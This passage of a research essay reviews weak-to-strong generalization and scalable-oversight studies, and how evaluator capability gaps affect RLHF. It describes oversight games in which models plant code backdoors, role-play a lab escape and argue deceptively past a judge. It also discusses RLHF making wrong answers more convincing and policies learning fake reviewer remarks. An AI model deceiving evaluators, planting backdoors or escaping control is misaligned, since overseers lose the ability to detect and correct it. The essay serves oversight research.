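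The starting models are a further problem because all four had probably learned much of what people prefer before the experiment began. Meta had already trained both Llama models to follow instructions. The Qwen models were finished chat models too, since Qwen's pretrained-only versions have "Base" in their names. If feedback mostly elicits knowledge from pretraining, earlier training had already elicited some of it.

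The study's main result concerns whether a reward model trained on one dataset works on another. On a new dataset, students trained in the ordinary way scored 6.4 points below a large model trained on that dataset's correct labels. A large model trained on correct labels from the original dataset still fell 5.2 points short, so weak labels accounted for the other 1.2. Penalizing students for moving too far from their original internal representations cut the part due to weak labels to 0.2 points. These results are useful evidence that preferences carry over poorly between datasets, but much weaker evidence that weak labels are nearly harmless, because the supervisors were at most 5.3 points below the ceiling.

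### What happens when researchers widen the gap?

In *Co-Supervised Learning*, Liu and Alahi (2024) used little compute to vary the gap by changing only the supervisor. They started from the image experiment in which AlexNet supervised a DINO vision transformer, and retrained AlexNet's final layer for different numbers of steps. Some of the resulting supervisors were nearly as good as the original, and others were much worse. The student's ceiling was about 74% throughout. The PGR was high when the supervisor was close to that ceiling, and it fell steadily as the supervisor got worse.

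The out-judging explanation predicts this pattern. But a lower PGR doesn't always mean a smaller improvement. If the ceiling is 74% accuracy, a student with a PGR of 60% would finish six points ahead of a supervisor at 64%, while a student with a PGR of 20% would finish eight points ahead of a supervisor at 34%. To tell whether the feedback is losing its value, researchers also need to compare the student's accuracy after training with what it could do before. The result also comes from image classification. The GPT-4 family's chess scores show a similar pattern, but on its language benchmarks the PGR rose with student size.

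Liu and Alahi's remedy was to replace the single supervisor with a group of specialists. The student first trains on a generalist's labels. For each image, the method then finds the specialist whose label is closest to the student's current answer, discards labels that look unreliable, and trains the student again. Narrower specialists take over in later rounds. On the same image benchmark, this beat a single supervisor by more than 15%. Human expertise is also divided among specialists, so a model may take longer to surpass a team of graders than to surpass any one of them. However, matching specialists to the student's own answers is risky, because a student with a firm misconception will tend to be matched with a specialist who shares it.

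*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied wider capability gaps by having language models play games in which one side tries to get something past an overseer and the overseer tries to stop it. In the debate game, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and the overseer judges. The study rated each model separately in each role, then compared these ratings with the model's Chatbot Arena rating.

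In debates about TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, judges with higher Arena ratings did better, but the debaters' success hardly depended on their own ratings. The judge's ability therefore mattered more than the gap between judge and debater. Similarly, in Gao and colleagues' experiments, the quality of the reward model mattered more than the size of the policy.

Overseers seemed to do worse in a game where models planted backdoors in code. More capable models succeeded more often, and overseers' ability to catch them improved more slowly. Stronger models did better mostly because more of their backdoors worked. A working backdoor was no harder to detect when a stronger model had written it, so someone who looked only at the ratings could mistake better programming for better deception.

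Engels and colleagues then estimated that oversight across a gap of 400 Arena points would succeed 51.7% of the time for debate, 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for a role-played escape from a laboratory. These estimates come from fitted lines, not from games between models 400 points apart. They also assume a chain of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which checks an even stronger one. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of two steps that each work 72% of the time succeeds about 52% of the time.

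Debate's lead over the other games is also partly due to chance, since a judge who guesses at random wins half of single debates, while a player who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The researchers also only instructed the models to deceive and did not train them to do it. Training against a particular judge, as RLHF does, could produce arguments that work better on that judge.

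### Do results from small models carry over to large ones?

Even if an academic group found a clear effect at 8 billion parameters, it might not hold for the models people use. Wen and colleagues tested this in Anthropic's automated search for weak-to-strong methods. They chose Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and Qwen3-4B-Base because the gap between them was substantial, the small model did better than guessing, and each training run took under two hours. On that pair, Claude agents reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.97, compared with 0.23 for human researchers, at a cost of about $18,000.

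The agents had developed their methods using only chat comparisons, and the methods were somewhat less effective on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, with no change of model. Another reached 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. It relied on the student's predictions before training, which were much poorer for code.

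The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 produced no significant improvement. Anthropic's summary says the trial used the agents' most effective method, but the full report says it used the one with a PGR of 0.78. That method relies on the strong model's own preferences, which were too weak to help on Anthropic's production data. The researchers suspect they elicited these preferences badly, because they only asked the model to choose between A and B and never let it reason first. The trial changed the model, the data and the training system at once, so it doesn't show that scale caused this result. However, the researchers report that ideas involving reinforcement learning mostly failed on the small models and might have worked on larger ones.

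Chen and colleagues had more success. Their agents looked for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception and sycophancy, in models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. For all ten, the chosen method still worked on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. This may be because, unlike in the weak-to-strong search, each method had to do well on three to five benchmarks at once. When the researchers tried using only one, the resulting method did not generalize.

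Still, 4.7 times larger is under 0.7 orders of magnitude, about the gap between Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the agents' best score is the highest of roughly 150 noisy ones. If 150 equally good methods each had a random scoring error of about one point, the winner would look more than two and a half points better than it was. These methods improved a model's behavior using benchmarks as the guide, and none of them had to work with a supervisor that couldn't judge the answers.

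Results from small models could also mislead us about the direction of a trend. Canale proves that if a quantity is a sum of positive power laws in model size, a single power law fitted to small models will underestimate it for large ones, because the faster-growing terms are hard to detect at first and dominate later. Canale applies this to the effort needed to correct a model's faults, but the proof holds for any quantity of this form.

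It could apply to the two opposite effects of a more capable policy, which makes fewer mistakes but more convincing ones. With N as the policy's size relative to the smallest one tested, let the harm from an evaluator's mistakes have one part that shrinks and one that grows:

harm = 0.99 × N^(−0.5) + 0.01 × N^(0.5)

Between N = 1 and N = 10, harm falls from 1 to 0.34, so a larger policy looks safer. Harm is lowest at N = 99 and rises back to 0.35 by N = 1,000, where a power law through the first two points would have predicted 0.04. A group that could afford to test only the first tenfold range would see harm fall and miss the later increase.

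These numbers are invented, and the theorem fails if some part of the harm levels off, as error rates eventually must. But in Canale's measurements, the compute needed for correction does grow faster with size among larger models, as the theorem predicts. For stated dispositions such as a wish for power, it grew as N^0.48 over the whole Qwen2.5 family and as N^0.59 from 7 billion parameters upwards. For false answers, the exponent rose from −0.05 to 0.63. The intervals for the larger models are wide, and for false answers part of the apparent advantage of size came from large models starting closer to the target.

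Experiments on small models can miss a remedy as well as a problem. Paul Christiano expected debate, and the related method of breaking a question into smaller ones, to start working in an interesting way with models the size of Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3. By his own account, he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Someone who tested debate at the scale he expected could have concluded that it didn't work.

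In Engels and colleagues' model of oversight, a player performs poorly until its general ability passes a threshold, then improves with ability until it reaches a plateau. If that is right, a wide gap between two weak models is a poor substitute for a wide gap between two strong ones. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, debate helped when Qwen3.5-35B was the judge but barely helped when Qwen3-4B was, even though the policy Qwen3-4B judged was more than eight times its size.

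### Cheaper ways to get a wide gap

The cheapest way to create a large gap is to handicap the evaluator. In Bowman and colleagues' story experiment, people working alone with a five-minute limit scored 45 points below the experts. That is more than eight times the widest gap in the preference-shift study, and creating it required no large model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues used similar limits when they tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing.

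Researchers could give different groups of evaluators one, three or ten minutes to judge the same answers, which would show how the harm from training depends on the size of the gap. If the judge is a model, they could limit its reasoning or, like Liu and Alahi, stop its training early. The handicap should apply only to the evaluator. In the experiment that Chandna and colleagues criticized, it also applied to the policy.

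Handicapping an evaluator can't reproduce a lack of ability. A hurried reader who misses a sentence she would have understood needs only ten more minutes, but someone assessing a proof beyond her understanding could spend a week on it and be just as easily fooled. Experiments with handicapped evaluators are therefore probably more informative about RLHF as companies practice it now, with busy graders, than about models that surpass everyone who checks them.

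Researchers can choose tasks by their accuracy gap with almost no extra work, by training the supervisor and the ceiling model first and dropping any task on which the two models score about the same. Tasks with wider gaps need far fewer test pairs. With the same 15% disagreement as before, measuring a PGR to within ten percentage points takes about 24,000 test pairs if the gap is five points, 6,000 if it is ten and 1,500 if it is twenty. Wider gaps usually bring more disagreement, which raises these numbers somewhat. To show that the PGR falls as the gap widens, researchers need this precision at several gaps.

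Human preference data is poorly suited to studying wide capability gaps because people disagree about which chatbot reply is better. Even a large model trained on correct labels reached only 71% to 73% accuracy on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons. The gap between a weak judge and a strong one can be wider in mathematics, programming and questions about long texts, and these tasks have answers that researchers can hide from the evaluator. But such tasks are somewhat less realistic tests of RLHF, since much of it concerns tone, tact and other matters with no answer key.

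Starting from base models, as Burns and colleagues did, prevents earlier preference training from affecting the result, but it limits which models can be used. Qwen2.5 has base versions in seven sizes up to 72 billion parameters, but Qwen3-32B has no base version. Using base models of different sizes from one family is the best available way to vary the student while holding the evaluator fixed. Canale recommends at least five sizes spread over two orders of magnitude.

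Repeated runs matter most for the largest models, where researchers are most tempted to skip them. Canale planned three runs for each smaller Qwen2.5 model but only one at 72 billion parameters. In that run, sycophancy seemed much harder to correct than in the 32-billion-parameter model. Two further runs showed no such jump. Without them, one unlucky run would have looked like the start of a dangerous trend.

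Groups that can't afford reinforcement learning on a 72-billion-parameter model could use best-of-n sampling and check whether the weak evaluator's picks get better or worse as the number of answers grows. This doesn't require training the policy, and Gao and colleagues saw over-optimization with it too. But it would miss tricks that a policy learns only over many rounds of training, such as the fake reviewers' remarks in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.
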